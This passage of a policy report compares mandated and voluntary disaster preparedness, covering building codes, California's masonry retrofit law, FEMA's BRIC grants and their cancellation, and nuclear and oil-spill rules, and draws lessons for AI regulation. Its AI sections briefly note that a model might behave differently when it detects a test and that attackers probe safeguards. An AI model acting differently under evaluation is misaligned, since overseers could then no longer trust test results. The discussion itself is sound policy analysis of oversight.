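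For hurricanes, Baylis and Boomhower noted that the two earlier studies of building codes had conflicted. A much larger study has since appeared. Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026) describes how David Wolf, Kenji Takeuchi and colleagues detected damaged roofs in southern Florida from images of the blue tarpaulins covering them. They had data on more than a million homes, and compared those built just before Florida's 2001 code took effect with those built just after. PreventionWeb reported that the newer homes were 22 percent less likely to suffer wind damage, and that the damage was about 27 percent less severe when it occurred. However, Florida's builders already had to follow older codes, so the study compares a stronger mandate with a weaker one.

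By April 2026, only Colorado had joined California in having a mandatory statewide wildfire code in force, according to Headwaters Economics' *Tracking western states diverse approaches to wildfire building codes*. Montana lets local governments adopt a limited code. Baylis and Boomhower counted Colorado among the states without a statewide code in their comparison, so future fires there could help test their results.

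### Brick buildings and earthquakes

Unreinforced masonry buildings, mostly brick structures from before the mid-1930s, have no steel to hold them together, and their walls can come away from the floors and roof in an earthquake. A 1986 California law required 365 city and county governments near active faults to list these buildings, set up a programme to reduce the danger by 1990 and report their progress. Each government could choose its own kind of programme.

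The California Seismic Safety Commission's *Status of the Unreinforced Masonry Building Law* (2006) compared the results of three kinds of city programme after most had run for about 16 years. Some cities ordered owners to strengthen their unreinforced masonry buildings or otherwise reduce the risk by a deadline. Others ran programmes they called voluntary, which required owners to have the building evaluated and then state in a public letter the date by which they intended to retrofit it. A third group only wrote to warn owners that buildings of this type do badly in earthquakes.

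| Programme | Governments | Buildings | Retrofitted | Demolished | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory strengthening | 134 | 19,043 | 70% | 17% | 87% |
| Voluntary strengthening | 39 | 1,269 | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| Notification only | 46 | 1,487 | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Other programmes | 41 | 3,737 | 15% | 11% | 26% |
| No programme | 23 | 409 | 4% | 27% | 31% |

Local governments had complied very well on paper, with 98 percent of the buildings in some kind of programme. The outcome for each building depended on what its programme required. Owners in the voluntary programmes still had a legal duty, but they could meet it with an evaluation and a letter.

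Owners who received only a warning did less than owners in places with no programme. The difference probably means little, because most of the activity in places without programmes was demolition, and with only 409 buildings there, a few redevelopment projects could account for the difference.

The 87 percent also overstates how many buildings now meet the usual safety standard. In the mandatory programmes, owners brought 52 percent of the buildings up to the state's model code or an equivalent. They retrofitted another 18 percent to local standards, which may only partly meet the model code. The rest of the 87 percent were demolished.

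Financial incentives made a smaller difference than mandates. The average retrofit rate was 20 percent in the eight cities that combined a voluntary programme with incentives and 14 percent in the 31 places that offered none, a gap of 6 points. The gap between mandatory and voluntary programmes was 54 points. The Commission concluded that incentives seem to help but that the existing ones were usually too small. Its comparison does not account for how much each city offered. The whole law was expected to cost about $4 billion, or more than $150,000 per building, so a modest tax break or fee waiver would have covered little of the cost. With only eight cities offering incentives, one or two with unusually high rates could also account for the whole difference.

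The main comparison also has a selection problem. Cities that require expensive retrofits may be richer, or have owners who already worry about earthquakes, and owners there might have retrofitted more under any programme. The programmes also started at different times. Los Angeles passed its ordinance in 1981, five years before the state law, while some other programmes were just starting in 2006.

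Only 134 of the 283 governments with masonry buildings answered the survey in 2006. Another 51 had already dealt with all their buildings, which left 98 without a recent report, and the Commission used answers from earlier years for many places. Old answers would usually understate progress, because owners rarely undo a retrofit, but they could still distort the comparison if one kind of city replied less often. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole 54-point difference, but the true effect of compulsion could be much smaller.

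It is also unclear who paid for the work. The mandatory ordinances required owners to do it, so owners were initially responsible for paying. Some cities may have helped with loans or tax relief, but the Commission compared incentives only for voluntary programmes. The 87 percent therefore can't be treated as the result of an unfunded mandate, because some of it may come from mandates combined with financial help. The Commission recommended that the state make strengthening compulsory for all these buildings, and also that local governments with little progress offer incentives.

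An essay from the Hoover Institution opposes both mandates and broad subsidies for wildfire protection. It argues that mandates lag behind the science, and that California cannot legally force owners to alter buildings that met the code when they were built. The legal claim seems to conflict with the masonry ordinances, which ordered owners to alter buildings at least 50 years old, although the law may differ for homes at risk of fire. The warning that mandates lag behind the science is fair, and Baylis and Boomhower similarly say that a regulator who misjudges the danger, or the value of a precaution, can force people to waste money.

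A mandate also needs enforcement. California had long required owners to put warning signs on unreinforced masonry buildings, but there was no penalty for ignoring the rule. In 2004, only 276 buildings had a sign, about 1 percent of the total. The state then introduced penalties, and by 2006 the number had risen to 758, still only about 3 percent.

### Duties to write a plan

The masonry law placed a duty on governments and led some of them to place duties on owners. Most disaster planning in the United States works similarly, with a higher level of government telling a lower one to produce a plan. A local plan might map the land that floods, set a goal of keeping new homes off it and propose zoning rules to meet that goal.

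Researchers usually grade these plans against a checklist, giving credit for good information about the hazard, clear goals and specific policies. A high grade matters only if the city acts on the plan and those actions reduce the damage in a disaster.

Philip Berke and colleagues compared 139 local plans from five states, some of which required hazard planning, in *Enhancing Plan Quality* (1996). The plans were generally better in the states that required them. In *Plans Can Matter!* (1994), Raymond Burby and Linda Dalton found that land-use plans led local governments to limit building in hazardous areas, and that state mandates helped. But states choose whether to pass such mandates, so some of the difference may come from the states that pass them already having voters who care more about hazards, or better planners.

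The federal government has less power over local land use, so it relies mostly on conditions attached to money. Under the Disaster Mitigation Act of 2000, a city or county must have a plan approved by FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and update it every five years to qualify for certain grants. *Impacts of Federal and State Hazard Mitigation Policies on Local Land Use Policy* (Berke, Lyles and Smith, 2014) found that state policy affected what local governments did about land use, but federal policy did not.

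One likely reason is that a state can order its cities to change their zoning, whereas FEMA can only withhold a grant. The research method may also explain part of the contrast. Researchers can compare cities under different state rules, but the federal condition is much the same everywhere, so an effect that raised every city's efforts by the same amount would be hard to detect.

Lyles and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2023 by grading two successive waves of plans from the same 84 jurisdictions. The plans had improved little, and their quality stayed close to the minimum needed for federal funds. Local planners have a reason to stop there, since FEMA's approval makes their jurisdictions eligible for the grants and a much better plan would not usually bring in more money. US regulators have accepted some equally thin spill response plans from oil companies.

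These results suggest that renewing a plan every five years does not by itself improve it. They don't prove that the federal requirement is useless, because some of the 84 jurisdictions might have had no plan without it, and Lyles and colleagues had no comparison group that wasn't subject to it. None of the four planning studies measured damage in later disasters, so the evidence that plans save lives or property is much weaker than the evidence for building codes.

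### Results, documents and AI testing

The more successful rules required a physical feature that an inspector could check, such as a Class A roof or a strengthened wall, and that engineers had good reason to connect with a building surviving a fire or earthquake. None of them required survival itself, which nobody could have verified in advance. The planning rules and the voluntary masonry programmes mostly required a document about the danger and let its author decide whether to change anything else.

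The masonry programmes come closest to a direct test of required against voluntary protection, because they covered the same kind of building under the same state law. The difference is harder to judge from the planning studies, because researchers measured plans and zoning rather than damage. Documents can still be useful, as the state's fire maps were, because accepting a map brought a building code into force.

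An AI law could require a developer to publish a safety policy, or forbid release until outside experts had spent a set number of hours trying to break the model's safeguards and had failed. For incident response, it could require a company to have a shutdown plan, or to shut a model down within an hour in an unannounced exercise. In both cases, the evidence from buildings favours requiring companies to pass a test, provided that the test is a good guide to what happens in a real emergency.

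That condition is much harder to meet for AI. A roof that resists a burning brand in a laboratory will probably resist one in a wildfire, but a model that passes an evaluation may still fail when a prompt is reworded in a way nobody tried. It may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. If the required test is poor, passing it is just a formality. Wildfires also exposed thousands of homes, which let Baylis and Boomhower check whether the code worked. Nobody has data on 55,000 comparable AI incidents.

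The large AI developers already do a lot of testing, so μ in the formula for the gain from a mandate may be well above the one-third that Baylis and Boomhower assumed for homeowners, and a mandate would then change less. But their model adds up the benefits home by home, so it does not cover weakest-link cases, in which the few developers who would not test voluntarily could account for most of the danger.

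AI is easier to regulate than housing in that its products are replaced sooner. Building codes take a long time to cover most homes because most homes are old. United Policyholders estimated that only about a million homes had been built in California since the wildfire codes took effect. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a rule for new releases would soon cover most of the models in use, though not older models whose weights are already public.

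The same speed would make a fixed standard go out of date. California changed its roofing rules in 1995, 1997 and 1999, then waited until 2008 for the next major revision. That gap was tolerable because fire doesn't adapt to building codes, whereas people attacking an AI model study its safeguards to find ways around them. A law that named particular tests could be obsolete within a year, so legislators would probably have to let an agency choose and update the tests.

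## Disaster grants: take-up, interruptions and effects on local effort

Building codes set requirements for owners, but the federal government more often offers money for protection and lets communities decide whether to apply. FEMA funds mitigation, which is work that reduces the damage from later disasters, such as flood walls, tornado shelters and stronger bridges. Auditors have tracked how much of this money led to finished work. In 2025 FEMA tried to cancel the largest pre-disaster programme, but a court stopped it.

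### Money before and after a disaster

Most mitigation money arrives after a disaster. Under the Hazard Mitigation Grant Program, a state can get money only once the president has declared a major disaster. It then receives an additional 7.5 to 15 percent of the disaster aid FEMA gives it. A state with $1 billion in aid could get up to $150 million for mitigation, or up to $200 million if it already had what FEMA calls an enhanced mitigation plan. A state that plans well can therefore get more money, but only if it later has a major disaster.

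The Pew Charitable Trusts put total funding for FEMA's three mitigation programmes from 2007 to 2016 at $8.3 billion, adjusted for inflation. The post-disaster programme accounted for $6.9 billion, a programme meant to reduce claims on federal flood insurance for $844 million, and the general Pre-Disaster Mitigation programme for only $512 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also counted mitigation that FEMA funds while repairing damaged public buildings. Its report *Disaster Resilience* (2021) gives a total of over $11 billion for fiscal years 2010 to 2018, with 88 percent awarded after disasters.

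Money that arrives after a disaster can still be useful, because a flood shows which streets are in danger and raising a house costs less when the owner has to rebuild it anyway. But the places that have just had a disaster are not always the most likely to have the next one, and a state that has happened to avoid disasters for 20 years gets little from this programme.

A law Congress passed in 2018 led FEMA to replace its pre-disaster programme with Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC). BRIC offered $4.8 billion over its first four fiscal years, roughly nine times what the old programme had spent in ten years.

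A grant applicant usually has to pay 25 percent of the project's cost. It also needs a FEMA-approved hazard plan, a requirement that seems to have produced many minimal plans. The applicant must generally show that the project is cost-effective because, according to GAO, federal law and FEMA policy allow funding only for such projects.

This benefit-cost test compares the damage a project should prevent over its lifetime with what the project costs. Suppose a $4 million pumping station would prevent an average of $300,000 in flood damage a year for 50 years. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year, those savings are worth $4.1 million today, so the project barely passes. At 3 percent, they are worth $7.7 million. The test also tends to favour places with expensive property, because the same depth of water does costlier damage there.

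### The estimate of $6 saved for every $1

Supporters of disaster mitigation often say that it saves $6 for every dollar the federal government spends. The figure comes from *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018), by the National Institute of Building Sciences, a non-profit that Congress set up. The study covered 23 years of grants from FEMA and two other federal agencies, worth about $27 billion. It estimated how often floods, high winds, earthquakes and wildfires would strike the protected places, and how much each event would cost with and without the mitigation work. The costs included deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress and lost business as well as damaged property. The estimated savings were about $160 billion. Flood projects had the highest return, at about $7 per dollar, and earthquake and wildfire projects had the lowest, at about $3.

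Most of these savings are forecasts. FEMA also carries out loss avoidance studies, which estimate the damage a real disaster would have caused without the project. GAO found that FEMA had completed 22 of these studies in 20 years. Fifteen covered floods, six covered hurricanes and one covered a tornado, but none covered an earthquake or a wildfire. Using a real disaster makes the estimates more convincing in one way, but the studies cover only projects that a disaster has tested.

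Even if the $6 figure is right, it is an average over past projects, so it can't show whether the government should spend more. If four projects cost $1 million each and save $12 million, $7 million, $4 million and $1 million, the average return is $6 per dollar, but the last project only breaks even, so a weaker fifth would not be worth building. If the four instead save $7 million, $6 million, $6 million and $5 million, the average is the same, but a fifth would probably be well worth building.

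Applicants asked BRIC for $15.7 billion, more than three times the money on offer, and most construction projects had to pass the benefit-cost test to compete. If the applicants' calculations were sound, FEMA was turning down many projects worth more than they cost. That is better evidence of a shortfall than the $6 average. However, the applicants did the calculations themselves and would have paid only about a quarter of the bill, so they had an incentive to be optimistic.

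A 2024 study funded by the US Chamber of Commerce gave a higher estimate of $13 saved per dollar spent, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026). The study counted wider economic effects along with damage and cleanup, so it doesn't show that the $6 estimate was too low.

### Who manages to apply

Applying takes skills that many small places lack. GAO interviewed officials from 12 state and local jurisdictions. Officials from ten said the applications were complex and slow, and officials from eight said applicants lacked the technical capacity to apply successfully. The sample was too small to represent the country and wasn't random, but it covered a range of hazards and grant amounts. FEMA has since simplified some of the work, for instance by publishing a standard benefit figure for hospital generators so that applicants needn't calculate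 their own.

The school district of Cuba City, Wisconsin, has 670 students and two buildings from 1960 with windows in every room. In late 2020 it applied, with a consultant's help, for a FEMA BRIC grant for a tornado shelter (Lieberman 2026, *A School Wants a Tornado Shelter*). FEMA first rejected the application, then selected it in August 2022, and the district spent the next three years on paperwork. Neighbouring Minnesota requires a shelter in every new school and in larger extensions, but such a rule would not have helped children in old buildings like Cuba City's. Lieberman reports that the cost of storm shelters rose after the Minnesota rule began, so the mandate may have made voluntary protection more expensive in Wisconsin.

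Grant records also miss the places that never apply. Applications to BRIC could far exceed its funds even if the towns in most danger stayed away, and critics had complained that the programme favoured coastal states and was hard for rural areas to use. When FEMA reopened it in 2026, the agency gave priority to new applicants and poor communities. It also limited any one applicant to 15 percent of the money (FEMA, 2026). But CBS News reported that the agency had stopped paying for hazard planning and ended its direct technical help. A town without an engineer may lose more from having no help with its application than it gains from priority.

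### How much money became finished work

To award a mitigation grant, FEMA selects an application, reviews it in detail, and then obligates (legally commits) the money. The community usually pays for the work first and claims the cost back. A press release about a selected project may therefore come years before any construction.

GAO published a report on BRIC in autumn 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026) reports that Congress had made $4.8 billion available, and that by March 2025 FEMA had awarded 1,245 subgrants (grants that reach a local project through its state) worth about $2.5 billion. FEMA had reimbursed $62 million, 1.3 percent of the $4.8 billion, and closed out 37 subgrants. Another 700 applications worth about $2.2 billion were waiting in the second stage of its review. FEMA took a median of seven to nine months to finish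 reviewing an application and award the money.

All these figures predate the cancellation, so the cancellation did not cause the slow progress. But the 1.3 percent figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because large projects take years to design and build, the newest grants had barely started, and reimbursement comes after the work.

The oldest grants give a fairer picture. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) lists the amounts for each round.

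| Fiscal year | Offered | Requested | Selected | Obligated by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $500 million | $3.1 billion | $487 million | $251 million |
| 2021 | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $987 million | $364 million |
| 2022 | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $359 million |
| 2023 | $1.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $991 million | $39 million |

More than five years after fiscal 2020 ended, FEMA had obligated only about half the money it had chosen to award in that year's grant round. It had obligated some money for 93 percent of the projects, so a large part of the shortfall must come from projects with only part of their money obligated.

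The Congressional Research Service counts about $1 billion obligated, far less than the $2.5 billion GAO counts as awarded, although both cover almost the same number of projects. The most likely explanation is that FEMA commits money for big projects in phases, paying for design before it commits to construction, and that GAO's figure includes the later phases. By either count, FEMA had not firmly committed at least $2 billion of the money on offer.

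Like BRIC, FEMA's flood mitigation grants moved slowly. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, found that FEMA had selected nearly $715 million of these grants for fiscal 2023 but had awarded four of them by August 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Four Grants, $700 Million, and a Sandbox That No Longer Exists* (2026).

Delaying a project leaves people exposed and also raises its cost. Suppose a town plans a $16 million flood scheme with a $12 million grant and pays the other $4 million. If construction costs rise by 5 percent a year for five years and the grant stays the same, the town's share more than doubles, to $8.4 million. In CBS News' *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*, Chris Currie, who directs GAO's homeland security work, said that many projects couldn't continue because they had become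 twice as expensive. San Bernardino County had allowed for five years of cost increases when it applied, and still expected its $15 million flood project to stay within budget.

### BRIC's cancellation and return

On January 6, 2025, FEMA invited applications for another $750 million of BRIC grants. It withdrew the invitation in mid-February, after President Trump took office. On April 4 it announced that it was ending the programme, which it called wasteful and ineffective, and would take back undistributed money. This affected nearly 700 projects, according to FEMA data, and CBS News put the halted funding at about $3.6 billion. Currie said GAO found little rationale behind the decision, which FEMA had made quickly and haphazardly.

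Highlands, New Jersey, a flood-prone borough of about 5,000 people, lost an expected $12 million federal grant towards a $16 million drainage scheme. Brey (2026), in *When Federal Resilience Grants Disappear*, notes that the grant was nearly as large as the borough's annual budget. Highlands couldn't replace the money, so officials split the plan into parts and tried to fund them one at a time. In Cuba City, the school superintendent learned from news reports that a tornado shelter had lost its grant.

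Twenty states sued in July 2025. FEMA's acting head told the court that the agency had not ended BRIC, but the same month FEMA published a report to Congress that showed it moving $4.07 billion from the BRIC account to its general disaster fund. On August 5, the judge relied partly on that report in barring FEMA from spending the money on anything other than BRIC while the case continued (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Stearns, 2025).

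On December 11, 2025, the judge ruled the cancellation unlawful and permanently forbade it. FEMA said it would comply but gave no timetable, and the states went back to court in February. In *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order* (Stearns, 2026), dated March 6, the judge gave FEMA 21 days to issue the invitation it had cancelled the year before. He acknowledged that layoffs and a budget freeze explained some of the delay.

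FEMA opened applications for $1 billion on March 25, two days before the deadline. The funding covered fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and states had 120 days to apply. A week earlier, FEMA had described the changes as a return to the programme's original statutory intent (FEMA 2026).

Reopening applications didn't release the money for older projects. Cuba City was still waiting in May 2026. In November, CBS News reported that FEMA had approved none of California's pending BRIC projects that year, citing emergency management sources, and that some communities had given up on theirs. FEMA had meanwhile invited new applications. It told GAO in September that it agreed with the recommendations for faster reviews and was exploring how to carry them out.

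The interruption extended beyond BRIC. The Department of Homeland Security ended 362 grants in 2025 and withdrew about $1 billion from them, nearly all of it FEMA money, according to GAO's *DHS Grants*. From June 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem also required her office to review every grant above $100,000. Her successor dropped the rule in April 2026, but NPR's *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration* (2026) found that FEMA still owed communities almost $10 billion, much of it for repairs they had already paid for.

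One stalled project would have helped more than 500 households around Placerville, California, to fireproof their homes. County staff had spent three years preparing it, and FEMA had not responded to the plan for over a year.

### A duty on the funder

The states won because Congress had limited what FEMA could do with the money. FEMA had a legal duty as the agency that was supposed to fund the projects, but no law required Highlands to build drains or Cuba City to build a shelter.

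Climate Litigation Database's *Washington v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* summarises the three grounds for the December ruling. First, a law passed after Hurricane Katrina forbids the Secretary of Homeland Security from substantially reducing FEMA's functions without permission from Congress, and ending BRIC without a replacement substantially reduced its mitigation work. Second, FEMA broke a 2024 appropriations act by moving pre-disaster money to post-disaster programmes. Third, it failed to give the states the minimum funding that the law promised them. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* (2025) quotes the judge calling the cancellation an "unlawful Executive encroachment" on Congress's power over spending.

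The government's argument also depended on where the money came from. The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 gave BRIC $1 billion over five years, and the government accepted that it couldn't spend this on anything else. The rest came from the 6 percent of its disaster fund that FEMA had set aside each year, which the government argued it could still use for other purposes. The judge thought the law probably restricted the government's use of this money once it had allocated it to BRIC.

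Without these laws, the states could still have objected to ending BRIC as bad policy, but they would have had much weaker grounds for a lawsuit. No statute set out CAISI's tasks in mid-2026, so an administration that wanted to close it would have faced fewer legal obstacles than FEMA did with BRIC.

The protection had limits even for BRIC. The Congressional Research Service points out that the December ruling did not require FEMA to award any particular grant and left it free to replace BRIC with a different mitigation programme later. FEMA could obey the order and still approve projects slowly. The lawsuit preserved the account, but nearly a year passed between the cancellation and the new invitation, and costs rose during that time. A legal deadline for reviewing applications would have addressed the delay more directly, if FEMA had the staff to meet it.

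Future funding is less secure than the money the states recovered. The 2021 act's last instalment was for fiscal 2026, and FEMA's monthly reports showed no new money set aside from the disaster fund since March 2025. Congress can also repeal its own requirements, so a duty on the funder protects a programme much better from a sitting administration than from a later Congress.

### Why politicians may prefer relief

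Elected officials may spend too little on disaster preparedness because voters don't reward it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared county votes in the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in each county. The president's party did better where it had delivered more relief money, but preparedness spending brought it no detectable gain, even though they estimated that each $1 of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

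The $15 estimate comes from the statistical relation between preparedness spending and later damage, so it is somewhat closer than the $6 average to measuring what extra spending achieves. But a few very large disasters can change it considerably, and places that spend more on preparedness may differ in other ways. The voting result is also less certain than it looks, because preparedness spending was much smaller than relief spending and its effect on votes would be harder to detect.

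BRIC's cancellation fits the theory only partly. About two-thirds of the counties that lost money had voted for President Trump in 2024, which suggests that the administration expected little political damage there. Yet Republican members of Congress objected along with Democrats. Preparedness spending could be easier to defend once the government has named the recipients than it was to start, because a town that was promised a flood wall knows what it has lost, while people who would have benefited from a programme that was never created have no specific loss to object to.

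Healy and Malhotra studied voters and the federal government. Their results explain why a national government might offer too little funding, but they don't show that a city will cut its own budget when a grant arrives.

### Households that expect help

Economists have looked for the Samaritan's dilemma, in which people prepare less because they expect to be rescued, mostly in households' decisions about flood insurance. In *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?* (2018), Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky found that larger FEMA grants to disaster victims reduced the average amount of cover people bought afterwards by several thousand dollars, but the share of households with any insurance did not fall.

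Frequently flooded places get more aid and also have better reasons to insure, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Kousky and colleagues therefore looked for differences in aid that did not merely reflect differences in flood damage. Aid may have had no effect on the number of policies because the law requires some recipients of federal aid to buy flood insurance to qualify for help next time, which offsets the aid's tendency to reduce insurance.

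Craig Landry, Dylan Turner and Daniel Petrolia found a larger effect in *Flood Insurance Market Penetration and Expectations of Disaster Assistance* (2021). Using a survey of coastal households, they estimated that people who expected government aid were 25 to 42 percent less likely to have flood insurance. The survey measured beliefs about aid, which are what matter for the Samaritan's dilemma. But people who can't afford insurance may come to count on aid because they have no alternative, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for this.

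Other studies found no such effect. Mark Browne and Robert Hoyt's *The Demand for Flood Insurance* (2000) found that people in states with more disaster aid bought more flood insurance. Frequent flooding probably increased both, so aid may still have reduced insurance purchases, but the result suggests that any reduction was smaller than the increase from fear of another flood. *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978), by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, found that most homeowners interviewed in areas prone to floods or earthquakes did not expect federal aid. Those homeowners could not have been relying on aid, but people may have come to expect more of it since the 1970s.

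The better-designed recent studies make it likely that disaster grants crowd out some household insurance. They provide much less evidence on whether grants also discourage protective measures, such as raising a house. Insurance only changes who pays for flood damage, so a family could reduce its cover without making a flood more damaging.

### What local governments do with their own money

Local governments have more reason than households to count on federal help. A flooded family may get a few thousand dollars, but FEMA normally pays at least 75 percent of the cost of repairing a city's roads, bridges and water plants after a major disaster. If households respond to small grants, cities might respond more strongly to these larger ones.

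The limited evidence doesn't show that local governments generally do less to protect themselves after receiving federal disaster relief. Raymond Burby and colleagues, in *Sharing Environmental Risks* (1991), found that local governments that had received relief did more to reduce future losses than those that had not. The relief may explain little of this difference, since those governments had also just been through a disaster, which tends to make people take the risk more seriously. The finding still counts against the idea that relief generally reduces local effort.

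State spending records are too poor to settle the matter. When the Pew Charitable Trusts surveyed states about fiscal years 2012 to 2016, 23 replied, and only eight had usable figures for mitigation's share of their disaster spending. That share ranged from a third in Arkansas to nothing in Maryland and Wyoming. Most of the 23 said their mitigation money went mainly to cost shares for federal programmes. Only five reported other mitigation spending, including $49 million for flood projects in Iowa.

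This pattern has two possible explanations. Federal grants may attract state money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the federal government adds $3 for each $1 from the state. Or states may have stopped funding their own projects because they would rather wait for ones where the federal government pays 75 percent. Telling these apart would require knowing what the states would have spent without the grants, and nobody has good data on that.

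A community can meet FEMA's cost-share requirements without contributing anything of its own. GAO's *Disaster Recovery* (2025) examined how communities use federal block grants from the housing department to meet them. A town that does this can build a project entirely with federal money, yet its share still appears in the records as local effort.

A large grant to a small place can crowd out only a little local spending relative to its size, because the place spends little to begin with. Suppose a town spends $200,000 a year on flood protection and receives a $12 million grant. Even if it cut its own flood budget to nothing for a year, the cut would equal less than 2 percent of the grant. When the borough of Highlands lost its grant, it had no reserve with which to finish the scheme. Crowding out is a more serious possibility in a large city that already has a substantial programme and could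 move its own money elsewhere.

Waiting for a grant may do more harm than cuts. FEMA generally won't pay for construction that began before it awarded the grant, so a town hoping for one has to delay building. If floods cost the town an average of $100,000 a year, a five-year wait costs $500,000. A town that would never have built the project alone loses nothing by waiting, but one that could have afforded a smaller version may end up worse off than if the programme had never existed, especially if the grant then falls through.

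FEMA's preparedness grants, which pay for responders' equipment, training and exercises, are a closer parallel to AI incident response than flood walls are. Currie told Federal News Network's *Readiness gaps may leave communities vulnerable when the next disaster strikes* (2026) that states had received over $60 billion in these grants since September 11, 2001, and that the money had improved their capabilities tremendously. But even experienced states still fell short in areas such as housing survivors, and in some areas states met less than 10 percent of the capabilities. GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series* (2025) analysed ten states' assessments and found wide variation, with particular difficulties in rural and poorer places.

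The figures show that two decades of funding did not bring every state up to a common minimum. They don't establish that the grants failed or that local governments cut their own spending, because there is no comparison with states that received no grants. States also submit the assessments to support their grant requests, which gives them a reason to report gaps. Housing survivors may have lagged partly because the federal government usually steps in to do it, which would be a state-level example of the Samaritan's dilemma. It may also be the most expensive item on the list.

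A grant programme for AI incident response would probably displace little local spending at first, since the work is so new. The greater early danger would be that a hospital or city postpones its own modest plan because it expects a federal grant to pay for a better one.

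## Case histories of required preparedness in nuclear power, oil, pipelines and hospitals

Grants let potential applicants decide whether to prepare. In nuclear power, oil, pipelines and health care, the US government eventually required some preparation. Companies and hospitals now bear most of the cost, and checks on whether their preparations would work range from full exercises to reviews of documents.

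### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Before 1979, an American nuclear plant could run even if the towns around it had no workable plan for an accident. Operators had to plan for emergencies on their own sites, but states could choose whether to seek federal approval for their plans, and Pennsylvania had not obtained it. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, partly melted down. The governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave, and more than 100,000 people left. There was no general evacuation, but after the accident the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, recognized that its emergency requirements were unsatisfactory.

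In 1980 the NRC made emergency plans a condition of the licence. An operator must submit its own plan and those of nearby state and local governments, and the NRC decides whether preparations on and off site give "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. Without that finding, a new plant cannot get an operating licence and an existing one may have to shut down. The plans cover the area within about 10 miles of the plant, where people might have to shelter or leave, and the area within about 50 miles, where food and water might be contaminated.

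FEMA assesses emergency preparations outside a nuclear plant and the NRC assesses those inside, according to NRC's *Task III.B*. The NRC then combines both assessments when it decides on licences and shutdowns. Every two years the operator and the surrounding governments hold a joint exercise, which FEMA evaluates under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021).

The exercises can expose failures that nobody would find by reading a plan. During an exercise in March 1997, staff at Three Mile Island failed to recognise that the simulated accident had become a general emergency, the most serious category. They also failed to assess whether people more than 10 miles away needed protection. After another exercise, the NRC was satisfied by late June that the plant had corrected these and two other weaknesses, but it was still considering enforcement action over the first two. The letters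 recording this appear in *Chronology of Emergency Preparedness Problems at Three Mile Island*, which the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert compiled to show the plant's faults. Even so, the episode suggests that the graders were willing to fail participants.

Nuclear operators pay for the federal part of this work, much as drug companies pay for reviews of new medicines. Under U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 5196e*, FEMA has had to charge them fees since fiscal 1999, and that year's fees had to cover at least the full expected cost of the programme. OpenOMB's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program*, a spending schedule, lists $30 million in expected collections and about $51 million available to spend, including money from earlier years. The fees average about half a million dollars for each of the country's roughly 55 plant sites, and together they are twice CAISI's funding for 2026.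 The NRC's own budget also comes almost entirely from the companies it regulates, under NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

The licence condition bound the operator, but meeting it depended on local governments. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the nearly finished Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in planning. The NRC changed its rules in 1987 so that it could consider a plan drawn up by the utility alone, and a 1988 executive order told FEMA to help where local governments would not. The owner still agreed with the state to close the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially. A law that forbade the release of an AI model until a government agency had tested it would give the agency a similar power to block the release, even if the only reason was a shortage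 of staff. The American AI Security Act avoids this by letting the developer go ahead once the review period runs out, although this leaves some reviews unfinished.

Since 1980, every operating plant has had a plan that people practise, including plants in poor rural counties that would have struggled to pay for one. It is harder to say whether the plans would save many lives. *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, from the industry trade body NEI, reports that no American plant has had a general emergency since the NRC set the current criteria. Exercises are limited evidence because participants know most of the dates well in advance, and a real accident might damage roads or phone networks that an exercise leaves intact.

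### Oil spills and the plan that listed walruses

The oil companies that ran the tanker terminal at Valdez, Alaska, had a state-approved spill response plan. When the Exxon Valdez hit a reef in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons, the barge that was supposed to carry the response equipment was out of service. The equipment arrived many hours later than the plan specified.

Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Owners of tankers and oil facilities must plan for a "worst case discharge" and secure in advance, by contract or other approved means, the private crews and equipment to deal with it. An owner without an approved plan generally may not handle oil. Few companies could afford their own fleet of skimmers, the vessels that collect floating oil, so most share. In 1990 a group of oil companies founded the Marine Spill Response Corporation, a non-profit that keeps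 vessels and crews around the coast, and commercial competitors followed. The mandate created steady demand for a service that no single company would have bought in full. Requiring AI developers to have incident responders under contract could create similar demand, and would suit small developers better than requiring them to employ their own.

Companies pay for this readiness themselves, and whoever causes a spill is liable for the cleanup up to a limit. A separate federal fund pays for the immediate response and compensates some victims, so the Coast Guard doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who is responsible. A tax of 9 cents a barrel has supplied most of the money, about $500 million a year on average according to Planetizen's *Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Reenacted* (2018). The fund's balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional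 Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

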